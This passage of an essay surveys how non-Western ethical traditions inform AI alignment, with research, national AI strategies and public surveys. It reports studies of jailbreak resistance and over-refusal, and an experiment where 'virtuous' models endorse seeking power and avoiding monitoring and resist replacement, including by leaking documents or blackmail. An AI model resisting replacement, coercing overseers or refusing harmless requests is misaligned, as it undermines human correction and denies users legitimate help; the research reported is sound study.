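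| Kantian | Probably the mother | Her son owes her for his upbringing, and saving her uses nobody merely as a means | Inferred |
| Ubuntu (Metz's version) | The mother, at least by default | People owe more to those with whom they have shared a life | Metz's account |
| Confucian | The mother | Affection for parents comes before humaneness towards others | Inferred from Mencius |
| Buddhist | Whoever would otherwise suffer more | Suffering matters equally, no matter whose it is | Inferred from Śāntideva |

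The non-Western traditions disagree with one another, as they do in the case of the father, the stranger and the single dose of painkiller. The Buddhist robot has most in common with the utilitarian one, and the Confucian robot probably acts like the Kantian one.

### Dharma as a set of rules

A few developers have gone beyond thought experiments. Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, describes a system for training language models on explicit principles and demonstrates it with a medical assistant based on Hindu ethics. Madan draws two of the assistant's principles, *ahimsa* (not harming) and *dharma* (duty), from texts such as the *Bhagavad Gita*. A third principle, helpfulness, covers clarity, completeness, relevance and empathy.

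During training, the assistant writes several answers to the same question, and another language model scores each one against the principles. Reinforcement learning then makes the better answers in each group more likely. Separate code checks the answers against fixed rules and lowers the reward for any that break one. An auditor can read these rules, which is an advantage over values encoded in a model's billions of parameters.

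Madan reports that training improved the assistant's adherence to its proper scope by 70.9% over the baseline, meaning that it more often declined non-medical questions. The link with *dharma* is reasonable, since Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna in the *Gita* that it is better to do one's own duty badly than another's well. But a Western hospital would also want its medical assistant to keep to medical questions.

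A more revealing test would set *ahimsa* against *dharma*, as the *Gita* does. Arjuna does not want to kill his relatives in battle, and Krishna tells him that his duty is to fight. A medical assistant might face a milder version of this conflict when someone describes an emergency outside its scope. If staying within its role would leave the person in danger, its designers have to rank the two principles. Madan uses the assistant to illustrate how developers could install any set of values, so whoever configures it decides the ranking.

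### Buddhist principles in a prompt

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, have a more ambitious aim. They doubt that outside controls will hold back a system far more intelligent than its makers, and want to build good conduct into how it understands the world. They propose four principles inspired by Buddhism:

- **Mindfulness.** The system keeps watch over its own reasoning and notices when a harmful subgoal appears.
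- **Emptiness.** It treats its goals and beliefs as provisional, so that it doesn't pursue any of them fanatically.
- **Non-duality.** It doesn't see a sharp boundary between itself and others, which leaves less reason to compete with them.
- **Boundless care.** It tries to help all beings flourish, without favouring some over others.

Developers could build these principles into a model's architecture, write them into a constitution (a list of principles that guides its training), or reward the model for using them in its reasoning. Laukkonen and colleagues tried a simpler method and asked GPT-4o to reflect on the principles before answering. The model did better on AILuminate, a test of whether models resist prompts designed to draw out dangerous answers, particularly when the instructions combined the principles.

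Two of the same researchers returned to the idea in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026). They gave 300 harmful requests to eight models from six companies, with and without a 171-word version of the principles. Without the contemplative prompt, three models were nearly always safe, and the other five gave safe answers between 36% and 72% of the time. The prompt sharply raised the rate for those five.

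A model can look safe by refusing everything, so the researchers also tested harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). One comparison prompt told the models they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes. This also made them safer, but largely because they refused far more questions, including harmless ones. The contemplative prompt raised refusals of harmless questions only a little.

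The result is useful but hard to attribute to Buddhism. The tax-evader prompt and the other identity prompts were single sentences, so the contemplative prompt's length or general moral tone might explain the difference. In another part of the study, a long conversation about arithmetic also made one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, harder to misuse. The obvious control would be a prompt of the same length, 171 words, taken from Kant. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026) proposes a reusable way to test such prompts in mental health care, partly because new models can make earlier results obsolete almost immediately.

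The tests also measure whether a model will help people make weapons or poisons, which nearly all traditions agree it shouldn't do. Neither study tests whether a contemplative model would toss a coin to choose between the mother and the visitor. The studies show that Buddhist-inspired wording can make a model safer by ordinary standards, but not that it gives the model Buddhist priorities.

The principles could also go wrong in a powerful system. A system that treats every goal as provisional may treat the goal of not harming people the same way. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on boundless care to prevent this. But a system that cared for everyone and saw no firm line between itself and them might help people in ways they don't want, like the marquis in the *Zhuangzi* who killed a seabird by treating it to wine and music.

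### Ubuntu in the workshop

Developers inspired by Ubuntu have concentrated more on how people build a system than on what it decides. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object to the way European rules treat trustworthiness as a property an expert can certify. They think trust is a moral relationship among a system's makers, its users and the people it affects. They offer four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity," which means telling people why the designers made the system as they did and which values it contains.

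They apply the principles to ordinary software development. Suppose a hospital wants a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would first help define its purpose, and later help choose the data and decide how it should explain its advice. They would also define success, perhaps as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without delays in treatment. After release, a committee representing all three groups would review the system regularly, and the hospital could return to an earlier version if an update made the advice worse.

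A machine built this way might act differently even if nobody programmed it to follow Ubuntu. Patients who live far from a clinic might accept more unnecessary prescriptions in return for fewer missed infections, and the developers would set the threshold accordingly. Amugongo and colleagues present the antibiotic system as an illustration, not a trial. To test the method, a hospital could develop the same tool with and without the workshops, then compare the two versions' advice and how much patients trust it.

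The process doesn't remove the need to rank values. Antibiotic resistance harms people who will never attend a workshop in that hospital, and a committee of local patients has little reason to speak for them. Amugongo and colleagues say the workshops should discuss resistance, but discussion may not be enough when the people harmed are strangers to the participants.

### Three constitutions, none of them non-Western

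Another way to test an ethical tradition is to train models on its picture of a good agent and see how they behave. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) did this in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, using three constitutions of ten articles each. Under the virtuous constitution, based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, the AI should judge every instruction for itself and seek its own rational flourishing. Under the subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's infamous account of the "natural slave" in the *Politics*, it should leave ultimate goals to people. Under the generic constitution, it should give helpful, harmless and honest answers.

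One model answered a prompt, and a model guided by a constitution then criticised and rewrote the answer. The researchers trained further models on the rewritten answers and asked them whether they would say each of 779 statements about wanting things such as power, wealth or freedom from monitoring. A separate test measured how readily the models helped with weapons, harassment and other misuse.

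At every level of training, the virtuous models endorsed the most statements that would be worrying in a very powerful AI system, and the subordinate models endorsed the fewest. But the subordinate models were the easiest to misuse, while the virtuous models were about as safe as the generic ones. Larger models followed the same pattern in 240 realistic scenarios. In some of these, an AI assistant learned from staff emails that its organisation planned to replace it, and the virtuous models resisted more often than the subordinate ones.

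No constitution draws on a non-Western source. The generic one is based on early work by Anthropic, whose 2023 principles included an instruction to avoid answers that a non-Western audience might find offensive. The closest instruction in the generic constitution is to be mindful of diverse audiences. Avoiding offence also falls far short of learning from a tradition.

The experiment tested only one idea of virtue, so the title is too broad. In the virtuous constitution, the AI's ultimate good is its own flourishing, and it exercises its excellence by helping people. An agent with that outlook has an obvious reason to resist replacement. In Ubuntu, by contrast, people become good through their relationships with others, and a Buddhist agent would have no permanent self to protect.

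Del Pinal and colleagues consider whether other accounts of flourishing might avoid the problem. They suspect that an agent without a strong sense of self or the right to demand reasons would again be subordinate, but they want researchers to explore other traditions. Confucians describe an agent who serves without always obeying. When a disciple asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him to oppose the ruler openly rather than deceive him. An AI system trained on this advice might openly refuse to help with a weapon but still let its operators shut it down.

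That is only a guess, and one reason for caution is that Mencius also defended killing a ruler who had ruined justice. A powerful machine should not decide which rulers deserve that. The experiment would also need to distinguish between kinds of resistance. Its replacement scenarios count asking the organisation to reconsider as resistance, along with leaking documents and blackmail, so a Confucian model that objected politely and then obeyed would look more dangerous than it was.

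### Do shared principles hide different rankings?

Most governments and companies have published lists of principles instead of constitutions. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, examines the Linking AI Principles project, a database of more than 100 such documents that covers the European Union, Japan, China and Canada, as well as companies such as Google, Baidu and Tencent. Younas finds the same themes throughout, including fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability.

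The same word can mean different things in different documents. Fairness may mean equity in a Western document, social harmony in a Confucian one and divine justice in an Islamic one. Transparency may mean open bureaucratic procedures or honesty between people who know each other. Younas sees the overlap as evidence that cultures are creating an ethics together, and notes that many of the documents cite or echo one another. But a ministry may copy phrases from an earlier document because they are respectable, and a keyword count can't distinguish copying from agreement.

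A list of published principles can't show how an institution ranks them. Suppose two hospitals publish the same principles, including privacy and transparency, and a patient's brother asks each of them for her diagnosis. One refuses because it puts her privacy first, while the other tells him because it believes it owes her family openness.

Governments may also mean different things by "safety". Younas argues that many traditions do not treat the arrival of powerful new beings as a catastrophe, and gives examples from Islamic accounts of the end of the world. One is the Dajjal, a great deceiver, which is a strange choice because Muslims traditionally pray for protection from him. Still, two governments could both promise safe AI while one meant preventing discrimination or accidents and the other meant preventing loss of control.

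The most widely endorsed list is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in 2021 through UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. COMEST, a UNESCO expert commission, had written a preparatory report. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, Van Norren (2022) examines that report from an Ubuntu perspective.

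Van Norren, who coordinated UNESCO affairs in the Netherlands from 2016 to 2020, objects that the report starts from individual human rights, sustainability and good governance, which may not fully fit an ethics of relatedness that includes past and future generations. On this reading, Ubuntu would favour sharing the benefits of AI over competing for them, and consensus over decisions by elected representatives. It would also strengthen group privacy and give reason for caution about machines that care for the old, since people build their moral personhood partly by giving such care.

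Van Norren thinks the experts relied mainly on Western "universal" principles and on earlier work by the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. This influence may partly explain the resemblance between documents that Younas takes as a sign of dialogue. Van Norren adds that consulting more African experts would not necessarily fix this, because many of them were educated in Westernised systems. That warning is fair, but it could also become an excuse to dismiss any African who supports human rights.

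The Recommendation partly answers the criticism. One of its four values is living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, on the grounds that every human belongs to a greater whole, which thrives when all its parts can thrive. It also calls for uncalculated solidarity, which Metz could cite in arguing against the utilitarians. But human rights and dignity come first in its list of values, and its ten principles include individual privacy but nothing comparable for groups.

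The Recommendation allows for conflicts between its principles. It tells governments to assess each conflict in context, keep any restriction proportionate and comply with human rights. This rules out some options, and the Recommendation says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Within those limits, it leaves open how to rank the principles. Two states could accept all of it and still disagree about whether a home robot should rescue the mother or the visitor, or whether to spend more on auditing loan software than on preventing a catastrophe. To find out how a state ranks the principles, one has to look at its laws and budget.

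## What do governments and the public in these regions put first?

Most African states have not published an AI strategy, so there are few laws or budgets to compare. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, instead studied what the more active governments write and say about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They then rated each government by hand on how strongly it promoted AI as a route to development and how much attention it gave to risks.

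### Development first in Africa

All thirteen national strategies rate high on development. Nigeria's government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to become Africa's AI hub. On safety, only Morocco's and Nigeria's strategies rate high, and six rate low (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia). "Safety" here covers any ethical or regulatory concern, so a high rating doesn't mean that a government worries about losing control of AI.

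African governments' discussions of AI risk are mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks and found very little discussion of "structural" ones, such as a few companies gaining too much power or advanced systems pursuing goals that harm people.

Nine countries appear in both sets of documents, so their leaders' statements can be compared with their strategies.

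| Government | Safety rating of strategy | Safety rating of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

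In four of the nine countries, leaders gave safety less attention in public than their country's strategy did. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Morocco is the only one of the nine that does not put development first, as its public statements rate medium on development and high on safety.

These ratings are rough. Iluobe and Selvan don't report whether a second person rating the same documents independently would have agreed with them. Some of their categories are also hard to apply. Kenya's strategy lists the power of digital platforms as a problem, which sounds like a structural risk, but they cite the strategy as an example of a government concentrating on proximate risks. The sample is also small, with thirty-five statements from eleven bodies, or about three each, so a single cautious speech could change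 a country's rating.

Language may also have affected the ratings. Iluobe and Selvan left out some statements they could not read or translate. Five of the six low-rated strategies come from countries where officials write mainly in French or Arabic, compared with one of the other seven. This could be a coincidence, but it would be worth asking French and Arabic speakers to rate the documents again.

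### An African safety agenda

African researchers want their governments to do more. Samuel Segun, who argued that AI endangers relationality and dignity, is the lead author of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a policy agenda written with colleagues from across the continent. It reports that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, whether by the government or by anyone else in the country. Kenya was the only one with government frameworks, government action and work by outside groups.

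The percentage is already out of date because it is based on data collected between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union adopted its continental strategy and South Africa published a draft policy framework. African states can also use older laws. According to the agenda, 36 of the continent's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

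Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

- protect the human rights of the people most exposed to economic and social harm from AI;
- set up an African AI safety institute;
- teach the public about AI;
- build an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- hold an African Union forum on AI safety and security every year.

They base the first step on international human rights standards, so even a group led by a scholar of African ethics did not think its main demand needed a separate African foundation. The agenda also covers more than most governments' lists of risks, since the institute would test the most advanced foreign models as well as local ones. This testing would be difficult with current resources, because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

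### China plans for loss of control

Chinese officials discuss loss of control much more openly. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that included the risk of AI systems seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. The third version, from September 2026, describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control, according to Mint's opinion column *AI race*.

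The strongest warning came two months later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article adds that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

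This warning takes up one sentence, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, algorithmic bias, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then turns to inequality, citing World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The remedies include red lines and keeping AI under human control, as well as computing power and training for poorer countries. Qing Yuan also quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping made four proposals, the first on innovation and development and the second on safety and control.

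Readers disagree about how much the essay matters. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown.

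Chinese officials have rejected calls for a slowdown. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the state newspaper China Daily described American executives' appeals for one as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently.

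### India prefers innovation to restraint

India's government is closer to the African ones. In national AI guidelines published in November 2025, its information technology ministry says under the heading "Innovation over Restraint" that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. The guidelines do list loss of control as a risk, alongside bias, malicious use and threats to national security.

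India's priorities were similar at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers chose the themes of people, planet and progress and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and others covered skills, science, social inclusion and access to computing power.

The summit's Sanskrit motto means "welfare for all, happiness for all." It echoes the Buddha's instruction to his first monks to travel for the good and happiness of the many. Governments rarely give an old ethical teaching such a prominent place in their AI policy. But the motto doesn't rank one risk above another, and a utilitarian could adopt it unchanged.

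### What the public worries about

Between February and May 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 41,113 adults in 35 countries and ran separate surveys in the United States. The middle-income countries included Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand, but not China. The table gives medians from Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), which compares 18 countries in each income group.

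| Answer | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
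| Have heard nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

People in poorer countries are less worried about AI but hardly any more excited about it, partly because more of them have no opinion yet. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in many middle-income countries, people with more education or higher household incomes are more likely to expect job losses, largely because fewer of them are unsure.

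But uncertainty can't explain most of the gap. Excluding people who were unsure, about 71% in the high-income countries and 55% in the middle-income ones expect fewer jobs. This narrows the gap only from 19 points to about 16. The adjusted figures are approximate because medians can't be combined exactly.

Other polls show more positive attitudes toward AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, though worry is high in Western ones. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness, often in the same people. These results may differ from Pew's partly because of the answer options, since Pew counts people who are both concerned and excited as a separate group.

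### Bias, privacy and loss of control

These averages don't show which of the three dangers people would put first. The best evidence that the public fears losing control of AI comes from the British research firm Public First, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. The most common fears included lost jobs, misuse and the loss of human control over advanced systems, and many people described AI "taking control."

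People outside philosophy and engineering share this fear, but Zhang and Johnson give no figures for it by country. Attitudes toward AI in general varied widely. Nigerians were the most likely to think AI would make society better, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic.

The clearest ranking of privacy and bias comes from an older study, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) draws on. The study, from 2023, covered 17 countries, including China, India and South Africa. People were most concerned about cybersecurity, followed closely by manipulation, loss of privacy and loss of jobs, and generally rated bias and inaccuracy lower. The lower rating doesn't show that bias is less serious. Anyone can imagine a stranger reading their messages, but a borrower rejected by a biased model may never learn why, and members of a majority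 may not expect bias to affect them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists. Of the 211 whose region is known, 167 were from North America or Europe, 17 from Asia and 2 from Africa. The resulting ranking may be well informed, but we can't infer from it what African or Asian experts would put first.

### What Africans in the field mean by trust

*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and worked with AI, studied it or had another professional interest in it. Most were recruited through two workshops on trust and AI in 2023, one in Namibia and one in Ghana. Nearly all of the 36 questions used five-point scales.

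Three-quarters of respondents agreed that AI would benefit everyone in society. They trusted it less when it used personal data, as in banking, hiring, government or policing. An overwhelming majority also agreed that people should always think of their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, since nobody succeeds alone. Most said that the community they grew up in had shaped their values.

The respondents were much less united about a second statement, that everyone has the right to do whatever they want and should not consider how their community might judge them. More than half of those from Namibia and South Africa agreed, while 83% of those from Zambia disagreed. These figures are weak evidence because some countries in the comparison had as few as five respondents, and 83% could mean five people out of six. The statement also combines two claims, so someone who believes in rights but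 cares about the neighbours' opinion has no good way to answer. Still, the answers suggest that agreement about family shouldn't be treated as a rejection of individual freedom.

When asked to define trust, people wrote about goodwill, honesty and loyalty as well as reliability. They mentioned privacy and security more than fairness, and nobody mentioned bias. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that this reflects public debate in Africa, which has concentrated on data protection because governments were consulting on new laws. They think differing awareness of bias may also explain why 76 of the 111 respondents living in Africa trusted medical AI, compared with only 16 of the 46 living elsewhere. Those living elsewhere may have heard more about racial discrimination in medicine. If so, both results reflect what people have heard about AI as much as the ethics they grew up with.

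The sample can't represent Africans in general, because nine in ten respondents had a university degree and the questions were in English. Amugongo and colleagues call the study exploratory and want others to interview people in their home languages.

### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad and colleagues ran the largest study of moral opinion about machines, *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Players of an online game decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill, making almost 40 million decisions across 233 countries and territories. They generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

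The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Awad and colleagues linked this to the respect for older people in more collectivist cultures, which fits Confucian teaching about parents. They also found patterns that had more to do with institutions. For example, players in poorer countries with a weaker rule of law were more willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

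The players had chosen to take part, and most were young, male and well educated. The game also forced them to discriminate. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option of having the car treat everyone equally, and most took it. The same year, Awad and colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three classic dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People everywhere ranked the three sacrifices in the same order. The share who approved varied between countries and was lower where people find it harder to leave old relationships and form new ones.

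This is decent evidence that culture affects how people judge a crash, but weak evidence of public priorities, because nobody had to choose between safer cars and fairer loans.

### Is it ethics, or money and power?

Governments in countries that share an ethical tradition often rank AI risks differently, which suggests that these traditions don't set national priorities. Egypt and Morocco both have large Sunni Muslim majorities, but Egypt's strategy rates low on safety and Morocco's rates high. Ubuntu has deep roots in both Zambia and South Africa, but Zambian leaders' statements rate low and South African leaders' statements rate medium-high.

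Priorities can also change faster than traditions. Bing Song described Chinese philosophers as fairly calm about existential risk and traced this to ideas more than two thousand years old. Yet *Qiushi* published a warning about human survival.

Qing Yuan does offer an ethical explanation for disagreements between countries. In the essay, Americans and Europeans start from the separate individual, while developing countries try to combine individual rights with the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. Relational philosophers make a similar argument, but Qing Yuan appeals to Xi's speeches and names no Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist thinker. The idea also suits a government that wants developing countries as allies. Global Times' *Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation* describes a United Nations group, co-chaired by China and Zambia, that helps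 countries build AI capacity. The two states have very different traditions but can lead the group together because both want the technology.

Income explains some of what the public thinks. In Pew's data, people in richer countries are more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs and increase inequality, perhaps because more of them do office work that AI can take over. But general concern about AI is much less related to income. Income is also a poor guide to African countries' AI strategies, since Nigeria is poorer per person than Egypt but gives safety far more attention.

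Some people think African governments say little about AI safety because it is a luxury they can afford only after providing schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the explanation, because disinformation and surveillance are already harming Africans and because technology companies help decide which issues governments take up. Their point about present harms is right, but it doesn't apply to the risk of losing control of AI, which African governments discuss least. The luxury explanation may be largely correct for that risk.

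A state's ability to act probably matters more. A ministry that already has a data protection law can extend it to AI, and a victim of a privacy breach can complain. No African regulator has an obvious way to stop a company in California from training a dangerous model. China has its own advanced developers, so its officials can write rules for them. But Mint's columnist reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating.

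Political interest explains some of what governments prioritize. Iluobe and Selvan point out that deepfakes often target politicians, which gives politicians a reason to act on them. Researchers routinely list surveillance among the harms in Africa, but Iluobe and Selvan did not find it among the main risks governments discuss, perhaps because governments carry it out themselves. Ugandan police, for example, have credited facial recognition with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) likewise attributes China's lower emphasis on privacy to its political system, although Confucian ideas about the family might seem an obvious explanation.

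Ethics may still influence these priorities, since putting development first can itself be a moral choice. Al-Ghazālī would have ranked food and medicine above most other goods, as would a utilitarian. In a poor country, ethics and income therefore often predict the same priorities, and surveys there can't easily separate their effects.

Rich Asian countries are a better test, and the results are mixed. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed surveys from 29 countries. On average, 57% of people would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with both. But Pew found that around seven in ten South Koreans expect AI to destroy jobs, a similar share to that in Australia and the United States.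 People in the Philippines, which is also in Asia but mostly Catholic and much poorer, were the most worried on every question the paper compared.

Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers, but even that could affect policy. If 38% of people were worried in half of the countries and 62% in the other half, the country would account for about 6% of the variation, and governments would face opposite majorities. Nationality is still a poor guide to what any one person thinks. The differences between countries may also have causes other than ethics. South Korea has more industrial robots per worker than any other country, so its people may be comfortable with robots simply because they are used to them.

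## What are the strongest objections to drawing on many traditions?

Some critics think that drawing on many traditions invites governments to claim that their culture requires a certain policy. If people's views on AI are hard to predict from their country's traditions, we should be wary of such claims.

### Culture as an excuse

Pak-Hang Wong takes non-Western thought seriously enough to have helped the IEEE with its chapter on classical ethics, but in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) he warns that governments and companies can use culture to defend abuses. They can claim that the local culture lacks the value at stake, for example that cameras on every street do no harm where people have never cared about privacy. Or they can claim that the culture has a conflicting value, such as a belief that the state ought to intervene in people's lives. Either claim makes foreign critics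 seem to be forcing Western values on others.

Philosophers who write about cultural differences can unintentionally help governments justify abuses. For example, a minister who wants to track dissidents could quote a sincere essay about openness in African ethics, and few foreign officials would know enough to reply.

The usual remedy is to appeal to human rights, since nearly every government has promised to respect them. Wong doubts that this is enough. He argues that people who want to base AI governance on human rights have mostly ignored cultural differences, although human rights theorists have long discussed them. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, agrees in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025). He adds that cultures which emphasise the community may not think individual rights very important.

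Wong proposes keeping human rights but making cultural values part of the argument for them. One reason is philosophical, since a theory of universal rights is incomplete if it doesn't explain what role culture should play. The other is practical, presumably because people will defend a right more readily if they can find reasons for it in their own tradition. Hongladarom's Buddhist defence of privacy illustrates how this could work.

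This proposal is also the best reply to the objection, because it lets critics answer a government using the same culture the government appeals to. Claims that a culture lacks some value are often false. In *What Should We Share?*, Wong (2009) responds to scholars who found no concept of privacy in Chinese, Japanese or Thai culture. He points out that a culture can lack a concept and still have deeper values that support it. By 2020 the Chinese government had banned more than 100 apps for violating users' privacy, which is hard to explain if privacy means nothing in China.

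Claims about conflicting values are harder to answer, because traditions do rank goods differently. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), an essay from an earlier debate about East Asia, notes that governments accused of arbitrary killing, slavery or genocide seldom try to justify these on cultural grounds. It argues that culture matters more for rights that lack universal agreement, and that even there, people often disagree about a right's priority rather than its content. So when a government says that its people put order before privacy, we should ask whether the people under surveillance agree, which is impossible to find out if the government jails its critics.

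### Whose Africa, and whose Asia?

Someone has to decide what "African" or "Asian" values are, and the people who choose one tradition to stand for the rest are usually people with power. Africa has 54 countries, and Ubuntu is only one of its ethical ideas. *Whose responsibility?*, a review of African work on responsible AI, also mentions *ujamaa*, a socialist idea of cooperative economics, and *umunna*, which emphasises family and social systems. In Asia, as Wong notes, Chinese culture alone includes Confucian, Daoist and Zen traditions, and Confucians belong to several schools.

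Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013), in *The end of ubuntu*, make this charge against South Africa's leaders. They argue that the new black elite has promoted ubuntu since apartheid ended to restore the dignity of the black masses and create a black identity. The government chose *Batho Pele*, "people first," as its slogan for public services. Elites elsewhere in Africa tried similar projects after independence, and Matolino and Kwindingwi write that these always ended in public failure.

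They also argue that ubuntu no longer fits the society it is supposed to guide. It developed in what they call "undifferentiated, small and tight-knit communities," whose members knew they depended on one another. In their view, industry and city life have destroyed those conditions, and talk of ubuntu is now mostly a tool for politicians.

Metz felt that this was directed at his own work and replied a year later in *Just the beginning for ubuntu* (2014), which accepts much of the political criticism. He agrees that politicians often tell a story in which Africans lived in harmony, lost it to European settlers and can now return to it, and that such stories leave little room for other ways of being African. But he argues that misuse doesn't refute a theory. Social Darwinists used evolution to argue that the state should let the poor die, but that didn't make evolution false. He adds that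 if philosophers have any influence on politicians, they can use it to criticise the misuse.

He replies in more detail to the claim about modern life. Hospitality to strangers is as much a part of ubuntu as closeness to neighbours, and people can practise it in Johannesburg. Old customs can also take new forms. The state could ask builders, book owners and retired people to set up school libraries together, much as neighbours once harvested each other's fields. A dozen homes could share a play area that all the adults watch. Legislators could look for policies they all accept, as Wiredu has proposed, instead of outvoting their opponents.

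Metz even defends bureaucracy, arguing that an office that treats people as numbers lacks some ubuntu, but one that serves them according to how well they get on with the clerk lacks far more. If he is right, a relational ethic could permit an automated benefits system, provided it served people well and treated them equally.

Matolino (2015), in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, calls this defence dogmatic. That seems unfair, since Metz gives a reason at each step. He keeps hospitality and sharing, drops sexism and conservatism, and redesigns the rest for a modern city. Because he can revise the theory so freely, he is safe from objections about African history, but he can no longer claim much authority from that history. He has to persuade people by argument, as Kant does.

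A writer who claims that "Africans believe" something about AI therefore has no good answer to Matolino and Kwindingwi. The writer can avoid their objection by attributing the view to a particular philosopher, such as Metz or Gyekye, and explaining why that philosopher holds it.

### Ubuntu as decoration

Even a careful account of Ubuntu may make no difference to what anyone does about AI. The Afrika Techno Policy essay *Beyond a buzzword*, which the University of Cape Town's Ethics Lab republished in September 2025, says that writers on the subject typically list some problems, such as bias or the exclusion of African voices. They then introduce Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, say that it promotes care, solidarity and harmony, and stop there. The recommendations in an article like that would be the same without Ubuntu.

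Other African scholars have noticed the problem. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) argues that Ubuntu does not provide a clear, workable framework for AI ethics, and finds that African governments' AI initiatives rarely mention it. In *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, a seminar at Stellenbosch, Nyamnjoh warned of tokenism, in which Ubuntu is treated as Africa's whole contribution. Nyamnjoh would rather use Ubuntu to ask who holds power over AI systems.

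A defender could reply that if people reach the same conclusion from Ubuntu, Kant and Buddhism, we have more reason to trust it. But agreement is weaker evidence when people haven't reached their views independently, and many African philosophers trained in departments that taught Kant.

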